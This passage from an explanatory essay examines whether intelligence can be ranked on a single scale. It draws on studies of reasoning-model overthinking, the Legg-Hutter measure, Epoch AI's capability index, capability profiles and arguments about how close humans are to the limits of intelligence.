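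On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did about as well as the reasoning versions or slightly better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions were clearly ahead on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on the largest.

The abstract says that ordinary models "outperform" on easy puzzles, but the main text says only that they perform comparably or even better. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. If a model's true success rate is 90%, its score on 25 attempts will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

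In another comparison, they gave both versions the same number of tokens and counted a success if any attempt was right. This favours short answers. Suppose a short answer takes 500 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while a long one takes 5,000 and is right 90% of the time. The ordinary model can make ten attempts with the tokens needed for one long answer, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But someone then has to pick out a right answer, which is simple for the Tower of Hanoi and much harder for, say, a medical diagnosis.

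Most of the controversy has been about the largest puzzles. In a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, yet the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing them. Lawsen also argued that long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi could exceed the models' output limits. In a small number of trials, he asked for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

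Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They reply that the collapse came well before any output limit. Lawsen accepts this, but thinks the models were cutting long answers short. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and cutting an answer short doesn't explain a wrong move. Giving the models the algorithm in advance didn't help either.

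These findings are compatible because a model can write down a rule correctly and still make mistakes when applying it hundreds of times. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete a 31-move solution 73% of the time and a 255-move solution only 8%. But length can't explain every failure, because Claude also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes just 11 moves.

This dispute doesn't affect the result for easy puzzles, where the reasoning model often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones.

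### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one task, models read a description of two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. In another version, the irrelevant material is computer code.

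To vary the amount of reasoning, the researchers either told the models how much to think or let each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones.

| Task | Model | How length varied | Accuracy with less reasoning | Accuracy with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant probabilities | Claude Opus 4 | Both ways | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
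| Counting, with five irrelevant probabilities | DeepSeek-R1 | Naturally | 70% | 30% |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | On instruction | Nearly 100% | About 80% |

R1's drop is the largest, but it is weaker evidence that longer reasoning makes answers worse. When a model's longest answer to a question is also its worst, confusion may have caused both the length and the poor answer. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the length themselves. Claude Opus 4 did, so the extra reasoning probably caused its drop.

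Results also differed between models. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with more reasoning when the distraction was code, but it had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such question might mention a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then ask how many rooms there are. Adding more irrelevant statements raised o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

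On another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, it moved away from this sensible prior and gave more weight to sleep and stress, which made its predictions worse. Giving the models a few examples of students with their actual grades largely fixed the problem.

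The drop also occurred on harder questions. On logic puzzles that require combining many clues, every model the researchers describe in detail did worse in its longer answers when the length was left open. When the researchers set the length, the results were mixed.

These tasks are a biased sample. Gema and colleagues first tried standard sets of arithmetic problems, and accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. They then designed tasks to make accuracy fall with longer reasoning. A search like this can show that such tasks exist, but not how often people will meet them in practice. The same applies to a weak Go program that researchers trained specifically to beat a strong one.

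Teo, in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, reports a test of four set-ups on 44 company invoices. The most expensive set-up resolved 91% of them without human help, while a budget one resolved 95% and a mid-priced one resolved them all. The expensive set-up therefore failed on four invoices that the mid-priced one handled. If the two were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all four disagreements going that way, so the result is suggestive at best.

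All the failures occurred in spotting duplicate invoices, where the strongest model hedged on borderline cases. Hedging is a fault if the aim is to avoid involving staff, but it could be worthwhile if paying an invoice twice is expensive.

### Are more intelligent systems a "hot mess"?

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal explains less of what they do. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. In his survey, one group of people ranked AI models, non-human beings, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

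The survey measured opinions, and people may mistake complexity for incoherence. A thermostat has one goal and a few possible actions, so its goal is easy to identify. A person with twenty goals looks less consistent, even if they pursue all twenty competently.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly on models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance, much as Gigerenzer and Brighton did for simple rules. Here, bias means the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and variance means its answer changes between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

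A model can therefore become more incoherent while getting better. Suppose an old model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.10 is variance, and a new one has an error of 0.08, of which 0.06 is variance. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although both bias and variance fall.

The experiments support only part of the theory. As models in the Qwen3 family got larger, their errors on easy questions became more coherent, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Their errors on the hardest questions became less coherent, though that trend was noisy.

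Across all the tasks and models, errors were less coherent when models reasoned for longer. Much of this is because models reason longer on harder questions, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. Those questions were about science and programming, and the longer answers were roughly as accurate as the shorter ones, which is another reason not to generalise from the distracting fruit questions.

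Inconsistent errors are also easier to correct. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to about a tenth, but doesn't reduce bias. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for an action that can't be undone.

### A test on which newer models did worse

Newer models don't always beat older ones either. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) interviews Hector Zenil of King's College London, whose team tested leading LLMs on finding the key features of data and predicting what comes next. Some newer versions scored lower than the versions they replaced. The team's standard of perfection is a system that predicts everything that isn't random, which is close to Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

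Zenil's explanation is that developers tune their models to do well on tests designed around human intelligence, and he counts Chollet's ARC puzzles among them. If he is right, the newer models lost some ability that those tests don't measure. But a model can also get worse at an unusual type of question for simpler reasons, such as a change in how it formats its answers. The newer models weren't weaker in general, since the same article describes LLMs solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

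### Flipping coins for a shared channel

A group of agents can also do worse when its members are more sophisticated. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven devices sharing a channel, as monitors and pumps in a hospital ward might. Each round, every device either tries to use the channel or holds back, and the channel jams if more than C devices try.

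In the simplest population, each device tries at random with probability C/7. In the others, a small LLM in each device uses the number of devices that tried in recent rounds to forecast how many will try next. The software around the model turns this forecast into a probability of trying. In the most elaborate population, devices also learn whether to follow or oppose their forecasts, and form groups with others that behave similarly.

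When the channel has room for only one device, that population jams it 91.5% of the time. For the coin-flippers, the chance that two or more try at once is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac67\right)^7 - 7\cdot\tfrac17\left(\tfrac67\right)^6 \approx 26\%$$

With room for five, the result reverses. The coin-flippers jam the channel about 36% of the time, and the learners almost never do.

The learners typically split into two opposing groups of three, plus one device on its own. Members of a group tend to act together, so three devices often try to use the channel at once. That overloads a channel with room for one or two devices, but not one with room for five.

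However, the coin-flippers had help, because whoever set the coin to C/7 knew the capacity and the number of devices, which the learners did not know. Much of the answer was therefore built into the coin, as it was into the chess tables.

The devices were also scored on something other than keeping the channel clear. Each earned a point for using the channel when it was clear or holding back when it was jammed. When the channel had room for one device, the learners that followed their forecasts scored in 84% of rounds, while a coin-flipper would score in about 23%. So the coin-flippers did better for the hospital but much worse by the standard the learners were trained on.

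Johnson used very small models, the largest with 410 million parameters. Mori and Johnson (2026, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*) had commercial LLMs play a similar game and told them the capacity and the number of players, which removes the coin's unfair advantage. With four players and room for two, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8%, and coin-flippers would do so in 31.25%.

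The gap between larger and smaller models may not be due to size. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities they had assigned to the models, which strongly affected the results. In a version with three players and room for one, large models told to be cautious overloaded the system 25% of the time, compared with 89% for those told to be optimistic.

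The comparison with the coin is more informative, because the models had all the information they needed to act at random with the right probability, but none of the 154 agents in the experiments settled into anything like that strategy. Agents that reason alike from the same history tend to reach the same conclusion at the same time, which they need to avoid in this task.

Better rules for the group can sometimes make up for this. Han (2026, *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*) found that rules helped simulated groups when they repaired a failure in how the group built up shared information, but lost their advantage when a stronger reasoner could do the same job directly.

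### Do models think less when a task is easy?

A model that matched its effort to the task would avoid most of the waste, but early reasoning models did this only crudely. In the results from Chen and colleagues, R1 lengthened its answers for harder problems by about the same factor as Llama, which has no special reasoning ability. R1 used 3.2 times as many tokens on competition problems as on elementary ones, and Llama used 3.3 times as many. R1's answers were about five times as long as Llama's on both kinds of problem.

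Models also failed to match the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the task. On the fruit questions, they reasoned longer as the researchers added irrelevant statements, though the counting was no harder. On Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles, they reasoned longer as difficulty increased, up to a point, then reasoned less just as they began to fail, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

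Some of this is easy to improve. Chen and colleagues cut QwQ's token use on the competition problems by 48.6%, without reducing accuracy, by training it on its own more efficient answers. In Hägele and colleagues' 2026 experiments, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their results and usually made their errors slightly more coherent, but the models' own long answers remained less coherent than their short ones. Those experiments and the earlier ones on overthinking used models released in 2025 or before, and newer models may match their effort to the task better.

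Developers can also combine a weak model with a strong one. Suppose 90% of a service's questions are like the elementary problems and 10% are like the competition ones. R1 alone would use an average of 1,031 tokens per question and get 97.0% right. Sending the easy questions to Llama and the rest to R1 would use an average of 420 tokens, 59% fewer, and the two models would get 95.7% right. If half the questions were hard, this split would use only 19% fewer tokens than R1 alone, because the hard questions account for most of the tokens.

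Those figures are based on the assumptions that sorting easy questions from hard ones takes no compute and is never wrong, and that both models use the same compute per token. If a small model uses much less compute per token, it can make many more attempts within the same budget. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that small models with the same computing budget can sometimes outperform much larger ones.

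## Can minds be ranked on a single scale?

Monkeys, rats and small language models have all beaten a stronger rival at something. Whether a result like that upsets a ranking of minds depends on the kind of ranking. Suppose three agents attempt an easy, a medium and a hard task, with these rates of success:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average if easy counts 90% | Average if all count equally |
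|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.931 | 0.597 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.915 | 0.717 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.863 | 0.650 |

B does better than C on every task, so B ranks above C whatever weight each task gets. This is an example of dominance, where one agent does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one.

Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the easy task counts for 90% and the others for 5% each, A leads. If all three count equally, B leads and A also falls behind C. When the medium and hard tasks have equal weight, A leads only if the easy task has more than five sixths of the total.

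A's win on the easy task therefore proves that B doesn't dominate A, but not that A is more intelligent or that rankings with B on top are wrong.

Dominance gets rarer as the list of tasks grows. If two agents were equally likely to win each task, and the results were independent, one of them would win every task on a list of three a quarter of the time, but every task on a list of ten only once in 512 times. Real results aren't independent, and how often one agent dominates depends heavily on how strongly the results are correlated.

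### A scale for every possible agent

One way to avoid choosing the tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, and the agent's score is

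$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, just as each extra bit halves the weight of an explanation in Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

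Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity by pointing out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its next value is 58. A test that marks 10 as correct rewards people for choosing the simpler explanation.

The measure puts some agents in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations scores higher than one that acts at random, since almost every environment has some regularity that the table can capture. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest score of all. Legg and Hutter could say only that people should do well in extremely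 simple environments, and that anything further would need experiments.

(A short program doesn't make an environment easy. The rules of Go are brief, and playing it well is hard. So the measure doesn't simply reward agents for being good at easy tasks.)

The length of a program depends on the programming language, an objection Gurevich also made to Chollet's formula. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the language could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple.

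Nine years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be. They used an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. It is like a choice between two doors, where the left door leads to no reward ever and the right door to the maximum reward forever. Suppose agent P, with a score of 0.6, would open the left door, and agent Q, with a score of 0.4, would open the right.

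Now invent a language in which every ordinary program is four bits longer, and give all the short codes this frees up to the two-door world. The ordinary environments together keep one sixteenth of their weight and the doors get the other fifteen sixteenths:

$$\Upsilon(P) = \tfrac{0.6}{16} + 0 \approx 0.04 \qquad \Upsilon(Q) = \tfrac{0.4}{16} + \tfrac{15}{16} \approx 0.96$$

Four bits have reversed the ranking of P and Q, though both behave exactly as before. Leike and Hutter proved more generally that for any agent that runs on a computer, even one that does nothing, some language gives it almost the highest possible score. An AIXI built for one language can also score close to the minimum in another.

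They also proved that when the list includes every environment a computer can simulate, no agent dominates any other. If two agents ever behave differently, one environment leads up to that moment and then rewards the first agent's choice forever and never rewards the second's. Another environment does the reverse. B dominated C only because the list had just three tasks. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, this means that one agent can be "better at everything" only if "everything" is restricted to some of these environments.

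### Could a natural language rescue the measure?

An obvious remedy is to allow only natural programming languages, since no programmer would design one around two doors. But nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", which is also a problem for Solomonoff's predictor.

Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to identify natural programming languages. He considered a process that hops at random from one language to another, with a hop more likely when a short program in the first language can run programs written in the second. The languages where the process spent most of its time would be natural, because others could easily imitate them. Müller found that the process never settles into stable proportions, so it doesn't single out any languages.

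Another proposal is to accept a language only if a short program in some standard language can run it. The two-door language would probably pass, because two doors take little space to describe. A strict enough limit might exclude it. But someone would still have to choose the standard language, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this only moves the original problem.

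The problem is much milder for pure prediction, because changing the language changes the number of errors an ideal predictor makes by at most a constant. A predictor gets the correct answer after every prediction, but an agent such as AIXI may never receive evidence of its mistake.

With any language that people actually use, the table-keeping agent would probably rank above the random one, because it does better on so many tasks. The measure is least reliable for the comparisons people care about most, such as a person against a machine that is better at some things and worse at others. This is the same problem as comparing A and B, but with infinitely many tasks. The measure's scores, like Chollet's, are also uncomputable.

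A high score wouldn't guarantee success in our world, even if everyone agreed on a language. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving car would do better on Earth because it starts with a lot of knowledge about roads.

### Do abilities go together?

This can be much less of a problem when ranking real agents, if those who do better at one task usually do better at others. The choice of weights then makes little difference, as with B and C.

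People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern across school subjects, and psychologists have since found positive correlations among all sorts of mental tests. They call the common dimension the general factor, or g, and IQ tests estimate it. IQ predicts school results and job performance moderately well, and people with higher IQs are less likely to die in accidents. Researchers have found similar but generally weaker correlations in mice and some other animals.

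AI models show the pattern too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

These results led Epoch to create the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number for general capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form,

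$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose α is 1 and a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. The model is 2 units above the old benchmark and 1 unit below the new one, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. A second model has taken only the new benchmark and scored 50%, so it is level with that benchmark and 3 units above the old one. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the old benchmark. In this way the index can compare models that have never taken the same test, including models released years apart.

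The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index is meant for generalist models, so a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field.

The correlations may exaggerate how much models have in common. Newer models usually have more computing power behind them and do better on nearly everything, so a sample from 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations between almost any two benchmarks. In the same way, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary in a sample of children aged 3 to 15. Epoch acknowledges that the correlations might be weaker among models released close together, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between.

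### Correlations without a common cause

Correlated scores don't prove that one underlying ability produces them. In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that separate abilities could become correlated by helping each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns facts that help with reasoning, which in turn helps the child get more out of reading.

Suppose that every child has a natural level of reading and a natural level of reasoning, and that the two are completely unrelated and vary equally from child to child. Each ability then ends up at its natural level plus half of the other ability's final level. A child with natural levels of 10 for reading and 20 for reasoning would reach about 26.7 and 33.3. If the boost is a fraction m of the other ability, the correlation between the final levels is

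$$r = \frac{2m}{1 + m^2}$$

which is 0.8 when m is one half and 0.38 when m is one fifth. A psychologist who tested these children would find a strong general factor, although nothing inside any child corresponds to it.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses estimates to fill gaps in the data, then finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between AI models. This sum gives a positive weight to every benchmark listed and explains about half of the variation. That could happen in a "deep" world, where developers improve a single ability and the others improve as a result, or in a "contingent" world, where abilities are separate but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

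The analysis also found a weaker pattern, only borderline significant, in which some models were good at operating a computer over many steps but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Epoch counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

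Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still do better on software than their general index suggests. But the gap in mathematics may be closing, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within a point of their general index.

A single score can be useful even if no single ability causes all the others. A price index, for example, is informative even though no single thing makes all prices rise. But a score that summarises separate abilities is less safe to apply to a new kind of agent. If one ability causes all the others, an unfamiliar mind that does well on a few tests should do well on the rest. But if the abilities merely grew together in schoolchildren, or AI developers improved them together, there is no reason to expect an octopus that does well on a few tests to do well on the others.

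### A ranking without a ruler

People often want to know which of two minds is better, and by how much. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI can show how much better one is than another. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but that doesn't make them 50% better.

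One of Lewis's examples uses the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes in half its attempts. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is measured in minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. If it is measured in doublings, the update was an advance of 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 for the rise from one minute to 293. Both scales put the models in the same order, and the data don't show which scale is right.

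Epoch says that, in theory, a 10-point gain in its index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the formula creates this equality. It treats a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark and a rise from 88% to 98% as equal gains in capability, about 2 units each when α is 1. If capability rose linearly with the score, the first gain would be almost four times as large as the second. Lewis notes that a formula based on straight lines fits the benchmark data about as well as Epoch's curve does.

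Lewis considers this choice a fairly minor problem, because it wouldn't change the broad trend much. He is more worried that the tests change along with the models. AI progress on the index seemed to speed up in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the older benchmarks. Some of the acceleration could come from the new tests, though he calls his evidence for this far from conclusive.

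The psychologist Joel Michell has made a more basic objection to psychological testing. As Lewis summarises it, psychologists assume that traits such as intelligence are quantities when they choose their statistical models, without establishing that this is true. Anyone can check that lengths add by laying two rods end to end, but no one knows how to add two intelligences in that way.

Michell also noticed that the kind of model the ECI uses can measure the distances between people only because people near a question's threshold sometimes pass and sometimes fail. If every threshold were perfectly sharp, so that anyone below it always failed and anyone above it always passed, the test would rank people without error but give no information about the distances between them. It seems strange for a real quantity to disappear as the measurement gets better. Lewis's possible answer is that the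 inconsistency is itself informative if ability really is a matter of probability.

The lack of a standard unit can also change the ranking when scores from different tasks are added together. Suppose we measure A's and B's success by the logarithm of the odds instead of the percentage. A's odds on the easy task are 99 to 1 and B's are 19 to 1, so A's small lead in percentage points becomes a large one. A now comes out ahead when the easy task has more than 36% of the weight, compared with 83% before. Only dominance is unaffected by the choice of scale, because B will still score above C on each task on any scale where higher is better.

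Lewis doesn't think measurement is hopeless. Early thermometers also gave conflicting readings, because mercury and alcohol expand at different rates. Physicists eventually developed a theory of temperature that resolved the conflict, but nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects the single scale. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, another formula about as plausible will give a very different score.

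A clearer definition of intelligence wouldn't remove this problem. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) proposes comparing people and AI by how well they predict the future and benefit from their predictions. Someone would still have to decide how much each prediction counts.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles that of typical humans, from strange intelligence, which combines abilities and failures in patterns people aren't used to. Human intelligence might look just as strange to a nonhuman observer. People see well but can't navigate by echoes, and they learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard.

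Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image-recognition programs. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, and the program will confidently mislabel it. Critics have concluded that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. In some cases the program is responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see.

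A ridiculous mistake therefore shows a gap in an AI system's abilities without showing that the system is unintelligent overall. Likewise, success on one kind of test doesn't show that a system is intelligent overall. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but the evidence linking those tests to wider abilities comes from studies of people. Lewis argues that single scores work because human brains are fairly similar to each other, as are language models. He expects much weaker correlations if each group took the other's tests.

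Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no set of weights is uniquely correct, but the choice of weights matters less when abilities are strongly correlated. They say that a single score loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, and a median correlation of 0.73 between AI benchmarks isn't weak. Their case is stronger for comparisons between people and machines, because correlations within each group offer little guidance there.

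The lack of correct weights also wouldn't matter if machines became better than people at everything people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think machines are more likely to remain better than people at some things and worse at others, because the two kinds of mind work so differently. This prediction is about technology and doesn't follow from the argument about weights.

### Capability profiles

A capability profile keeps an agent's performance levels separate instead of adding them up. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has long argued for evaluating AI this way. He had earlier helped devise the C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles graded by a version of program length that computers can calculate. Legg and Hutter discuss the C-Test as the test most closely related to their own measure.

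Hernández-Orallo's approach rates tasks by what they demand, such as memory or reasoning, and finds the level of each demand that an agent can handle. Suppose one agent can handle level 5 in memory and level 2 in reasoning, while another can handle level 3 in memory and level 4 in reasoning. If a new task needs memory at level 4 and reasoning at level 1, these profiles predict that the first agent will succeed and the second will struggle. Adding up each agent's levels would hide this difference, because both totals are 7.

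Someone still has to decide which demands to list and how to rate each task. But a bad list will tend to lead to bad predictions about new tasks, so other researchers can detect the problem. The weights in an overall score can't be tested this way unless the score is supposed to predict something.

Epoch AI publishes a short profile of this kind, with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model scoring 160 overall. Epoch scales every index to the same level as the general one, so the indices compare models with each other but can't show whether AI in general has improved more at mathematics or at software.

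### Beating a champion and losing to an amateur

Direct contests don't need weights, but they can also fail to produce a ranking. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play Go against KataGo, an engine much stronger than any human professional. Their program won nearly all of its games by luring KataGo into blunders, but it was otherwise a poor player that human amateurs could beat easily. KataGo beats those same amateurs, so the three players can't be put in order by who beats whom.

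Rating systems such as Elo, which chess players use, assume that this can't happen. They give each player a single number for strength and calculate the odds of every match from the difference between the two players' numbers. Suppose the engine beats the amateur 99% of the time and the amateur beats the attacker 90% of the time, which are odds of 99 to 1 and 9 to 1. Under Elo, these odds multiply, so the engine should beat the attacker with odds of 891 to 1, or 99.9% of the time. In fact the engine nearly always loses to the attacker. As Lewis notes, Elo works less well in games that behave like rock-paper-scissors.

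A tournament would always produce a winner, but the winner would depend on who entered. For example, ten players could each play all the others once, with the results following the circle and players of the same kind breaking even on average.

| Entrants | Engine's wins | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 engine, 1 attacker, 8 amateurs | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| 8 engines, 1 attacker, 1 amateur | 4.5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

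The mix of opponents has the same effect as the weights on tasks did for A and B.

Circles can also appear when agents don't compete directly. Suppose X, Y and Z finish in that order on one task, in the order Y, Z, X on another, and in the order Z, X, Y on a third. X then beats Y on two of the three tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so ranking agents by which one in each pair wins more tasks doesn't give an order either.

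### Which ranking is useful for what?

Someone choosing an agent for a particular job can weight each task by how often it comes up and how much mistakes on it cost, without needing a theory of general intelligence. If 90% of a company's work is like the easy task and every mistake costs the same, the company should choose A, even though B is better at most other things. If a mistake on the hard task costs a hundred times as much as one on the easy task, it should choose B.

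A single index such as IQ or the ECI works best for comparing agents of the same kind across a broad mixture of tasks, when nobody knows exactly which tasks will come up. It can show which of two language models is probably more capable overall, or that this year's models are ahead of last year's, but not that one model is twice as capable as another. It is a poor basis for ranking a mouse, Einstein and a language model on one scale, because the correlations that justify the index come from comparing agents of one kind.

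Head-to-head results are the best guide to a rematch between the same two players, but they are much less reliable for predicting how either would do against someone else. For a task nobody has tried yet, a capability profile is more useful, provided someone knows which abilities the task requires.

Legg and Hutter's measure can't rank real agents, but it shows how much we would have to assume to rank all agents on one scale. Leike and Hutter think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of language.

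The most ambitious claims about machines are closer to claims of dominance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a claim doesn't require weighting the domains, but it does require listing them. The word "virtually" allows machines to do worse than people in a few. Without it, a single task that people did better, however simple, would refute the claim.

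## How close are humans to the limit?

Machines can greatly outperform people only on tasks where people are far below the limit. Nobody has measured how far below the limit people are at thinking in general. The evidence consists of arguments about how predictable the world is and how brains evolved, and results from tasks where someone can calculate the best possible performance or a machine has already done better than people.

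### Chance, finite data and chaos

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that relatively few real-world mental tasks will be like chess, in which AI far outperforms people. They think people lose at chess because they are slow, and that most work doesn't require fast calculation. On many other tasks, they expect chance to make much of the error unavoidable, which limits how well anyone can do, and they think human performance is "essentially near that limit".

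They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them. This could be true even if people alone were far below the limit. Someone with a chess engine can always play the engine's moves, so the pair can be as good as the engine however badly the person plays alone.

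In July 2026, Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, made a related argument that even an infinitely advanced model with unlimited computing power can extract only so much from a given set of data, and that people can measure only so much of the world. Smith suggests that humans may already be near the maximum at the few things they specialise in, such as finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into judgement. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when recommending a place for lunch.

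The lunch example is hard to assess because a diner who enjoys the meal never finds out whether a better adviser would have picked a better restaurant. Smith offers the idea only as a possibility.

He also points to chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, start at size ε and make the forecast useless once they reach size E, the forecast lasts for

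$$t = d \log_2\frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

days. Suppose errors double every two days and the forecast becomes useless when they have grown a hundredfold. It then lasts about 13 days. Instruments ten times as precise would add less than 7 days, and instruments a thousand times as precise would add only 20.

A more intelligent forecaster with the same instruments can't get past 13 days. But if people's forecasts currently fail after 7 days because their equations are wrong, it could nearly double their range without any new data. The existence of a limit doesn't tell us which situation we are in, which is the main reply that Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, gives in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*

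Sotala accepts that no AI could make a single plan that allowed for everything, but an agent that keeps observing and adjusting its plan can manage with short forecasts. Chess experts can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, but they beat novices because they respond better to each new position.

### The distance from an ordinary person to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the gap in intelligence between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people imagine the two gaps are about the same size. On this view, the best human performance is a poor guide to the best possible performance, because all humans occupy one small region of the scale of intelligence.

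Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet supports this with an argument from genetics. If a new mental mechanism needed ten parts, each from a different gene, and half the population had each gene, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution can't build up a mechanism that works so rarely, so nearly everyone must share any complex mechanism in the brain, and Einstein can't have had much machinery that other people lack.

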